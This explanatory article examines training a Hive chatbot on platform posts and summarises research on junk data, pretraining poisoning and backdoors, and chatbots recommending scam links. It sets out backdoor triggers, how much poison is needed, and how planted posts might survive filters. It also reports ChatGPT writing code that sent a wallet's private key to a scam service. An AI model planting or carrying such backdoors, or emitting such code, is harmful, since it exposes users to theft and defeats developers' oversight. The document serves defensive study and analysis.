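The team plans to expand the data for Rafiki 2.0 to include all Threads and blog posts, every upvote, the lists of who follows whom, and other records that apps store on Hive. The post doesn't explain what the upvotes are for. They might help to recommend posts to users with similar tastes, a planned feature. If the team used them to decide which posts Rafiki should trust, authors who buy upvotes to increase their rewards could also gain influence over its answers.

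Including everything would also bring in the contests, automated tips and suspected AI text that the first version mostly avoided. The post doesn't mention filters. It says that every interaction helps refine the model, and that users can shape its answers with a "feedback" tag. It is unclear whether the tag changes the model or only gives the developers something to read. If it directly changed the model, a person with forty accounts could submit the same false correction forty times.

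The team doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of Rafiki. Without one, there is no way to tell whether the special training improves its answers. A useful test would put a few hundred questions about Hive to Rafiki and to an ordinary chatbot that could search the same posts. A reader of *Hive in an AI World* suggested a similar comparison between a Hive-based model and its rivals.

One of Rafiki's replies, under uyobong's post, says "You nailed the key points", repeats several of the post's claims about Rafiki, and offers to explain how to lock up LEO tokens. If version 2.0 is trained on everything on Hive, its training data will include this reply, and repeating the practice in later versions could contribute to model collapse. The team could fairly easily exclude Rafiki's own account, but it would be harder to exclude chatbot text that users post under their own names.

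## Training on popular and low-quality tweets: the "brain rot" experiment

INLEO's team plans to train Rafiki 2.0 on every Thread, so the chatbot would learn from many short social posts. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of similar text by giving four existing models extra training on tweets. Models trained on short, popular tweets did worse at reasoning and at using long documents than models trained on longer, less popular ones.

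"Brain rot" is slang for the mental dullness that people blame on trivial online content. When applied to a language model, the term is only a metaphor for lower test scores.

### Two definitions of junk

The researchers took a million public posts from Twitter, as X was then called, and kept the English ones. The paper dates them to 2010. That is hard to square with its use of posts longer than 100 tokens, because Twitter limited posts to 140 characters at the time. (Tokens in this section are words or pieces of words, not currency.)

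The first definition of junk, M1, combines engagement and length. A tweet counts as junk if it has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control tweets have more than 100 tokens and no more than 500 of these interactions.

The second definition, M2, is based on content. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label tweets as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait, promotional spam or boasts about an enviable lifestyle. Accurate, thoughtful or educational tweets counted as high-quality and served as the control. Human annotators agreed with 76% of the labels they checked. A well-sourced one-line correction with 2,000 likes would be junk under M1 but might be high-quality under M2.

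The M1 control tweets totaled only 1.22 million tokens, about as much text as ten novels. The researchers sampled the same amount of M1 junk and of each M2 group, so the amount of text can't explain the results. But the M1 junk tweets are each under 30 tokens, so there must be more than 40,000 of them, while the control has fewer than 12,200.

### Scores as the junk share rises

The four models, Llama3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B, had already finished pretraining and learned to follow instructions. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The researchers continued the pretraining with three passes through a mixture of junk and control tweets. This weakens a model's ability to follow instructions, so they then gave each model instruction tuning, which is training on sample requests and answers. They used 5,000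 examples from a dataset called Alpaca.

The researchers measured reasoning with the harder questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren, and asked the models to think step by step. The RULER test measured how well the models could find and combine information in texts of about 4,000 tokens. To assess safety, they had GPT-4o rate the models' responses to harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. The TRAIT questionnaire measured the models' personality traits. The table shows Llama3 8B's results under M1, with all scores out of 100.

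| Measure | Before training | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (ARC) | 77.2 | 74.9 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 57.2 |
| Long documents (RULER) | 93.9 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 86.1 | 81.6 | 71.0 |
| Safety risk (AdvBench, lower is better) | 61.4 | 77.6 | 91.6 | 80.2 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| Narcissism (TRAIT) | 33.5 | 18.9 | 22.8 | 29.9 | 21.8 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy (TRAIT) | 2.2 | 33.5 | 30.0 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 75.7 |

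Reasoning and long-document scores fell steadily as the share of junk rose, with the largest drop between 80% and 100%. With M2 junk, which did less damage, Llama's reasoning score stayed at about 77 until the training text was entirely junk, when it fell to 67.7.

Under M1, the other models' reasoning scores were 3.9 to 6.7 points lower with all junk than with none, compared with 17.7 points for Llama. On long documents, Qwen3 4B lost less than one point, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B lost 20. Xing and colleagues report an average effect of more than 0.3 standard deviations for both reasoning and long documents, but four models are too few to estimate the average precisely.

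The safety and personality results are weaker. Training on the control tweets alone raised Llama's safety risk from 61.4 to 77.6, and the risk did not rise steadily with the share of junk. The psychopathy score, which can look alarming, stayed below 3 in both Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B after training on M1 tweets. It also reflects only which answers a model picks on a questionnaire.

The paper's appendix and main table give different scores for some of the same Llama mixtures. With no junk, for example, the reasoning score is 72.1 in the appendix and 74.9 in the main table. That difference hardly changes the overall result, but the safety risk at 20% junk is 68.6 in the appendix and 91.6 in the main table. That gap is too large for these scores to show how a modest share of junk affects safety.

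### Skipped reasoning

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to sort Llama's errors on the reasoning test. After training on M1 junk alone, Llama got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong. In 74.8% of these, it gave an answer without any reasoning. In another 10.6% it reasoned without a plan, and in 1.2% it made a plan but skipped some of the steps. The researchers call all three kinds of error "thought-skipping". Factual errors made up only 11.8% of the failures.

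A tweet of fewer than 30 tokens rarely has room for an argument, so the model may just have learned to answer briefly. The researchers tested this by training Llama on short tweets regardless of their popularity. It made 402 errors and gave no reasoning in only 29.8% of them, so short text accounts for some of the damage but not all.

When the researchers selected tweets by popularity alone, training on tweets with more than 500 interactions led to a reasoning score of 54.1, compared with 70.7 for tweets with none. They don't know why the popular tweets led to a lower score. The M1 junk contained more anger and negative sentiment than its control, which may have contributed. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because the junk had fewer duplicates than the control.

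Thought-skipping also can't explain the whole decline, because Llama's score on the same questions fell by about six points even when the test didn't ask it to reason step by step.

### Attempts at repair

The researchers had Llama criticise and revise its own answers, but it made more errors. This approach might have worked if training on junk tweets had only made the model skip its reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini criticised the answers instead, thought-skipping fell to about its original level after six rounds, and many answers improved. However, GPT-4o-mini also pointed out mistakes in facts and logic, so some of the improvement came from a stronger model's help.

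The researchers also tried to repair the models with further training. Instruction tuning with 50,000 examples worked better than training on up to 1.2 million tokens of control tweets, but neither restored the original scores. After the best repair, Llama's reasoning score was still 17.3 points below the original, compared with 20 points before the repair. It recovered more on long documents, where the gap narrowed from about 23 points to 9.

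The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply internalised, but one modest attempt to repair it may be too little evidence for that. The tuning data had only 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and a large developer could use much more, including examples that show careful reasoning.

### How much was due to the junk?

Any extra training can make a model worse at things it used to do well. Xing and colleagues checked for this by training Llama on the same amount of text from C4 and on randomly chosen tweets. The scores for the M1 control come from the appendix.

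| Training text | Reasoning | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| M1 control tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| M1 junk | 57.2 | 71.0 |

C4 lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, as much as random tweets did, even though developers have used C4 to pretrain many models. The drop was just over half of that caused by the junk. On long documents, C4 did little harm, while random tweets did about three quarters as much damage as the junk. A likely reason is the lack of long text, since about half of the tweets in the collection had 30 tokens or fewer.

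The harm from extra training also depends on the model and the settings. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), continued pretraining on ordinary data caused only mild changes in a 3-billion-parameter model. In the brain rot experiment, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, mattered more for Llama than the junk did. Llama scored 87.6 on long documents when trained only on junk at a tenth of the usual rate, but 40.3 when trained only on control tweets at ten times the usual rate.

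Model size seems to offer less protection. Llama3 70B lost 5.1 points on the hard science questions after training on M1 junk, compared with 5.9 for the 8B model. The researchers compared the larger model only with its original version, so some of its loss may come from the extra training itself.

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication of the main result yet.

### Junk in a mixed corpus

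A model pretrained from scratch is trained on junk mixed with everything else. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models this way on samples of Common Crawl, with and without filters. In their smallest sample, of about 670 million tokens, the filters used to build the RefinedWeb corpus kept 13% of the text, and those used for DCLM kept 2.1%. The researchers measured how well each model predicted text from C4 and two other cleaned datasets.

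The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than with none. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after enough passes through it. A strict filter leaves a large model with little to learn from, and the discarded pages contained some useful text.

Mohri and colleagues also added pages with their words in random order. Adding several times more shuffled text than normal text still improved the 330-million-parameter model's results after long training. They suggest that a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" still teaches a model that France and Paris are connected, even when its words are shuffled.

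Their explanation is that a large model can handle bad text separately from good text, while a small one lacks the capacity. To do this, the model has to recognise which kind of text it is reading, and the benefit of the shuffled pages disappeared for the first word of a page, where the model has no earlier text to judge by. This may help explain why junk did so much more harm to Llama. When all the new text is junk, a model has no good text to contrast it with, and may learn to write that way all the time.

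These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text only with about 10³⁰ calculations, around 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. They also measured how well models predict text, not how safely they answer questions. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* that adding random noise to clean data could make training fail altogether, depending on the type and amount of noise and the size of the model.

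False statements are a separate problem. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages said it was Copenhagen. In a small check of four academic subjects, they found that pages supporting the correct answers outnumbered pages contradicting them by more than ten to one. But a little-known crypto wallet might have too few accurate pages about it to outnumber a thief's forty false posts.

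### When bad data helps

Some unpleasant text can even make a model easier to improve later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of each version's data. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

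Training on 4chan posts made the models' output more toxic, but it also helped the models recognise toxic text, which made the toxicity easier to remove. One way to remove it is steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares average toxicity scores, where lower is better.

| Correction | Clean data | With 10% 4chan |
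|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |

With weak steering, the model trained on some 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and it lost less of its general ability to predict text. The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan data made up more than about 10% of the training data.

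Paid posts might help in a similar way if they taught a model to recognise promotion so that a developer could suppress it. Nobody seems to have tested this. Li and colleagues had a specific fault to correct and a good way to measure it, but filler is harder to define.

Developers can also rewrite poor text before training on it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), replacing half of a high-quality dataset with rephrased low-quality web text raised the average test score by 1.17 points. Rephrasing could make a rambling Steemit post more useful, but it could also keep any false claims in the post and state them more clearly.

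### From viral tweets to paid posts

The M1 definition of junk resembles what InfoFi apps encouraged on X, short posts that drew engagement. It fits Steemit less well because a typical post there is far too long, although many replies would qualify. A post that earns a lot because its author bought a vote from Clara also hasn't attracted hundreds of readers, and may have none of the qualities that make a tweet go viral. On Farcaster, too, most rewards led people to post more but didn't bring their posts more likes.

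The experiment used fairly small models that had already finished pretraining, but its most important limitation is that the lowest nonzero share of junk it tested was 20%. At that share, Llama's reasoning and long-document scores were within about two points of the control. Steemit supplied at most 0.023% of C4, a share more than 800 times smaller. Even if much of that text is junk, these results give little reason to expect it to noticeably weaken a model's reasoning.

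Xing and colleagues say they were interested in companies that update a finished model with new text, which may come largely from one source. They were not trying to imitate pretraining on the whole web. Rafiki 2.0 could be an example of this if its team updates an existing model with Hive posts and little else. So could a general chatbot that a company regularly updates with the latest posts from X.

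A developer in that position could try to pick out the better posts before training. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test of this on 5,000 clean samples and 45,000 junk ones, modelled on the brain-rot data. The method, RISE, estimates which training examples would help a model most. Of the 5,000 samples it chose, 87.6% were clean, compared with 65.1% for a rival method. The junk consisted of short fragments, text full of links and other damaged material, which is probably easier to spot than a fluent post that someone wrote for the reward.

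## The 250-document experiment: how much poison a model needs

In the brain-rot experiment, even training on a mixture that was one-fifth junk tweets barely changed Llama's reasoning scores. Someone trying to plant a particular behaviour in a model may need far less text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a simple backdoor. The planted behaviour was harmless, and it is unclear how much of it would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

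### The percentage assumption

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters and tried four attacks. In three of them, a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product to another, or to get a fact wrong.

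The researchers then trained the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, as a developer would before releasing a chatbot. Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect, but the one involving harmful requests did not. The gibberish attack also persisted when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned.

At a share of 0.1%, an attacker needs a billion tokens of poisoned text for every trillion in the corpus. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, developers could make poisoning harder just by collecting more text. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test whether attackers need a fixed percentage or a fixed amount, because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which made the two equivalent.

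### 72 models

Souly and colleagues changed the size of the corpus and kept the number of poisoned documents the same. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw nearly 22 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each version three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

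The poison taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the output, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

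These results fit those of Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish attack clearly worked with about a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In the 250-document experiment, the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 100 of them contained 168,000 tokens and 250 contained 420,000. A threshold between those two totals would be consistent with both studies, although their documents had different formats.

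Extra clean text doesn't help much, probably because it almost never contains the trigger and so does little to counteract what the model learns from the poison. Larger models can also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the poison being a smaller share of their training data.

### A fixed count in a growing corpus

The table shows what share of each corpus the 250 documents made up and how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach 0.1%. The last row is an extrapolation to FineWeb, because nobody has run the experiment on a corpus that large.

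| Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 40 billion (2B model) | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 140 billion (7B model) | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 260 billion (13B model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 15 trillion (FineWeb, untested) | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, an attacker needs no more of them as training sets grow and has more places to put them. Souly and colleagues conclude that larger models may be easier to poison than smaller ones.

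Steemit supplied at least 6.1 million tokens of C4, more than 14 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents contained. C4 has about 156 billion tokens, which is within the range of training set sizes in the experiment. One site that pays people to post can therefore supply enough text to hold this much poison, though there is no sign that Steemit's pages did.

The comparison is rough, partly because the two studies counted tokens differently. The average Steemit post is also much shorter than the poisoned documents, so it would take about 1,400 posts of that length to supply 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues didn't compare short documents with long ones, so it is unclear whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more.

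### Fine-tuning and further clean training

The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Raising the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% barely changed how many poisoned examples the model needed.

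They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result, which they summarised with a fitted formula:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the size of the fine-tuning set and *β* is the number of poisoned examples in it. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern, but lowering the learning rate raised the number of examples needed to plant the German backdoor from 20 to 90.

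In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect as the trigger instead of a phrase. They report that 1% poison markedly increased a small model's toxic responses to text in that dialect. That was only about 40 poisoned examples alongside 4,000 clean ones.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. Pythia's German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. When they put all of Llama's poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

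Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Training poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers brought the attack's success rate below 30%. A similar set of 2,000 examples almost removed the backdoor from Pythia. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and a developer who didn't know could not choose examples so well. Ordinary safety training does, however, cover obvious dangers such as harmful requests.

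### What a paid platform would change

None of these researchers planted anything on Steemit, Hive or Farcaster, so any claim about how such platforms would affect an attack is an inference.

Cheap accounts would make an attacker's posts harder to notice and remove. If the wallet thief spread 250 posts over forty accounts, each account would publish about six, which is unremarkable, and removing one account's posts would leave about 244 in the corpus.

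Rewards could pay for some of the work. A helpful-looking recommendation could earn votes from ordinary readers, while a page of gibberish would probably earn nothing and might attract downvotes. The thief could also buy votes and recover the cost from the reward pool, as authors did on Steemit.

Permanent storage would give each post another chance with every new crawl, though it would also preserve the evidence against the thief.

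These advantages may matter less than they seem. If 250 documents are enough, an attacker could put them on a few ordinary websites at little cost and wouldn't need to be paid for posting. Publishing the text is easier than getting it into a model's training data and having its effect last through the rest of training.

### How a planted post could fail

A crawler first has to find the post. The post must then get through text extraction, quality filters and deduplication, and whatever the model learns from it must survive later training.

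Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on ordinary websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, and cleaned the text with the tools used for Dolma 3, an open corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

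page has comments × comment survives text extraction × page passes the filters = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If about 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. The researchers allow for a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting. They didn't test how well real websites would block the attempts.

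On Hive, the first probability would be close to 1 because anyone can post. The others may be quite different from those in this study. The study's filters judged whole pages, and the comment was often a small part of the page, whereas a post on Hive would be most of its page. Graf and colleagues also started with pages that Common Crawl had already saved, but Common Crawl's crawler may never reach a new account's posts.

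Deduplication made no difference in their test, presumably because the pages around the comments were all different. Rewriting was much more effective against some kinds of poison. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of them, while plain claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably destroy the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but could leave most of the thief's recommendations in place.

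Later training weakened the effect of planted recommendations, however. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one well-known brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 52 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.001% of those tokens, or about 520,000, made the model prefer the chosen brand 11.2 percentage points more often. After clean instruction tuning, the difference fell to 2.3 points. The effect might last longer for an obscure wallet, because a model would have seen little other text about it, but the study didn't test unfamiliar names.

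### Simple backdoors in small models

Anthropic carried out the 250-document study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Gibberish is an easy target because almost any nonsense will do. The largest model was also small by current standards, and its corpus was less than 2% the size of FineWeb. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show an attack surviving realistic later training.

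Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and tried to make them run a malicious command by poisoning only the pretraining text. They then used clean instruction tuning, training on preferred answers and, finally, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

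With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model. When the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text, the share previously assumed, it succeeded on up to 92.7% of prompts.

The 250 documents in this experiment may have had no effect because they were short. At about 200 tokens each, they contained only an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 of them barely worked, even though they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the gibberish attack needed. A more complex behaviour, more later training, or both seem to require more poison.

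The results also don't show that a fixed count is enough for this kind of attack. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on more clean text. Hu and colleagues trained each of these models only once, so chance may account for much of the difference.

Larger models can be more vulnerable to poisoning. When every model was trained on the same corpus with 0.1% poison, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The trigger in those tests was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate in the largest model was 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so a standard test of their abilities would not have revealed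 the problem.

### Looking for poison

Developers can search for poison in the data or in the finished model. *Rethinking KenLM* used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, to sort good pages from bad, but this method works poorly against poison that resembles normal writing. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes unusually unpredictable text. When set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.80% of the poison in a set of exam questions and none of the poison whose trigger depended on meaning. It performed poorly because the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones.

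*ToxScreen* (2026) describes a search for triggers in finished models. The researchers fine-tuned backdoors into six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, then tried many possible trigger tokens to see which ones set off the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The result is useful for single-token triggers, but longer ones would be much harder to find, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs.

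For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, for example by allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. These checks don't require knowing the trigger. They wouldn't stop a chatbot from recommending a fake wallet, because the chatbot only produces text and the user acts on it.

Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and looking for text that users have added since an earlier crawl. They haven't measured how well either method would work. On a platform such as Hive, rules based on how easily people can post might penalise nearly everything, including honest posts.

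Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs to find out how much poisoned data is needed and whether later training removes the backdoors. This would help answer the critics' question about model size without anyone attacking a real system.

### When clean data makes poison work

A developer could also check suspicious posts by training a small model on them alone and seeing whether it misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can miss a backdoor, because some poison works only when mixed with clean data.

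In their main experiment, the researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German words. Earlier work had found that a model can still pick up a trait from such lists if it started out identical to the model that wrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of the lists, and it never answered in German.

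They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction to use German. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the first name, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training can't explain the change.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the first name always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. The researchers express this in a simple formula:

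*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

*L* is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present, and *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of *q* ranges from 0, for clean examples unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for clean examples of the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. If *a* is 50 and *c* is 1,500, the researchers' illustrative values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

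The effect isn't limited to lists written by a model. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples with outdated bird names from a 19th-century book. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised the share of 19th-century-sounding answers from 8.1% to 71.9% when the trigger was present. In another test, the poisoned examples showed cheating on a task, with a prompt that asked for it. Harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when four fifths of the examples were clean.

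Clean data can help an attacker only up to a point. With 100,000 clean lists, the German backdoor still needed about 500 poisoned ones. The researchers ran the language experiments on only two small models, which they fine-tuned rather than pretrained, so it is unknown whether the same thing happens when a developer trains a large model on the web.

Fine-tuning a small model on posts from one platform, such as Hive, would be closer to these experiments. Honest advice about wallets could then provide the contrast for the thief's posts, if the thief's posts shared a feature that the honest ones lacked. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where examples came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources, but they have not yet tested whether this prevents the effect.

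## Scam links and planted falsehoods in deployed AI systems

The poisoning experiments used test models and copies of web pages, so nobody lost any money. Deployed chatbots, however, have recommended scam websites and repeated invented news. A model may have learned a false address in training, found it by searching the web while answering, or made it up, though people often blame poisoned training data. Some known cases clearly involved poisoned search results. None proves that someone poisoned a deployed model's training, though an audit of scam links in AI-written code comes closest.

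### A wallet emptied within half an hour

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a token on the Solana blockchain. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation, which the trader had published. ChatGPT's first scripts were harmless. When the trader said the program had to buy through the trading site pump.fun, ChatGPT wrote code that sent the wallet's private key to a service called SolanaApis. The trader went back to ChatGPT several times to fix errors in the script. Within 30 minutes of running the final version, the trader had lost everything in the wallet, about $2,500.

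SolanaApis was a scam. Honest trading services never ask for a wallet's private key, because anyone who has it can spend all the money in the wallet. *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* (Azuma, 2024) reports that a wallet suspected to be the attacker's held more than $100,000. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, called the incident AI poisoning, and Azuma thought ChatGPT had probably learned the link from contaminated training data.

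An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* gives a better explanation. The trader's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web. The dates also support this. The scammer had registered the domain only two months earlier, but the training data for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, ended in October 2023. If the trader was using GPT-4o, the model can't have learned the domain in training.

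The fake service was easy to find because Pump.fun had no official interface for this kind of program and the service's documentation used almost the same words as the trader's request. The scammer had also promoted it on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the scammer posted tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, some under accounts with convincing profiles. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of having been written with AI coding tools. These copies could end up in future training data even if GitHub deleted the originals.

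### Why scammers target crypto code

A scam web address in a crypto program can make money for the scammer immediately. Someone who steals a private key can empty the wallet at once, and there is no bank to block or reverse the payment, as there would be with a stolen bank password. The victim doesn't need to visit the scam website, because the program contacts it automatically.

One theft of $2,500 could pay for a lot of fake documentation. The spammers on X needed Kaito to reward their posts, but a wallet thief takes money from the victim, so ending a reward scheme would not remove the thief's motive. New crypto services also appear constantly, and many have few reliable pages about them, so a scammer who writes detailed instructions for one may have almost no competition.

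### From scam sites to programming requests

Chen and colleagues studied how often models produce such links without searching the web, in a paper that first appeared in 2025 as *Poisoned at Scale*. They started with two public blocklists of scam sites, containing 187,555 and 119,828 addresses, and found 28,570 pages that still worked and had readable text. They then used three models to write 265,114 short requests, mostly for computer code, based on the text of these pages.

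The researchers then gave the requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 and extracted every web address from the resulting code. They checked the addresses with three security services, ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. They counted a program as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. In total, about 43,800 of 1.06 million programs were malicious.

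The 4% figure covers only requests written from scam pages, not all AI-written code. The researchers had told the models to write requests likely to lead a chatbot to those pages. Of the 3,150 requests that produced malicious code from all four models, 1,991 named a known scam address or domain. A model that copies an address from the user's request may never have seen it before.

To test newer models, the researchers kept the other 1,159 requests and a random 400 of those that named a scam. Three of the researchers reviewed them and removed 182 that weren't requests for code, which left 1,377. About half are about cryptocurrency, partly because one of the blocklists specialises in it. The rest cover subjects such as online shops and flight check-in.

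The table shows how seven models released in 2025 responded. The last column covers only the 637 requests for which every model wrote code.

| Model | Requests blocked by its filter | Malicious, all 1,377 requests | Malicious, 637 shared requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 553 | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 22.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 115 | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 18 | 43.4% | 45.4% |
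| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 3 | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12 | 47.3% | 49.1% |

These rates are much higher than 4.24% because the researchers selected requests that all four earlier models had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best mainly by refusing to answer. On the shared requests, the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 was small enough to be due to chance.

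*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) gives figures from the earlier version of the study, which used 1,559 requests and found rates of 12.7% to 43.8%. The later version began with the same number of requests, but the researchers removed 182 unsuitable ones, which made little difference to the overall results.

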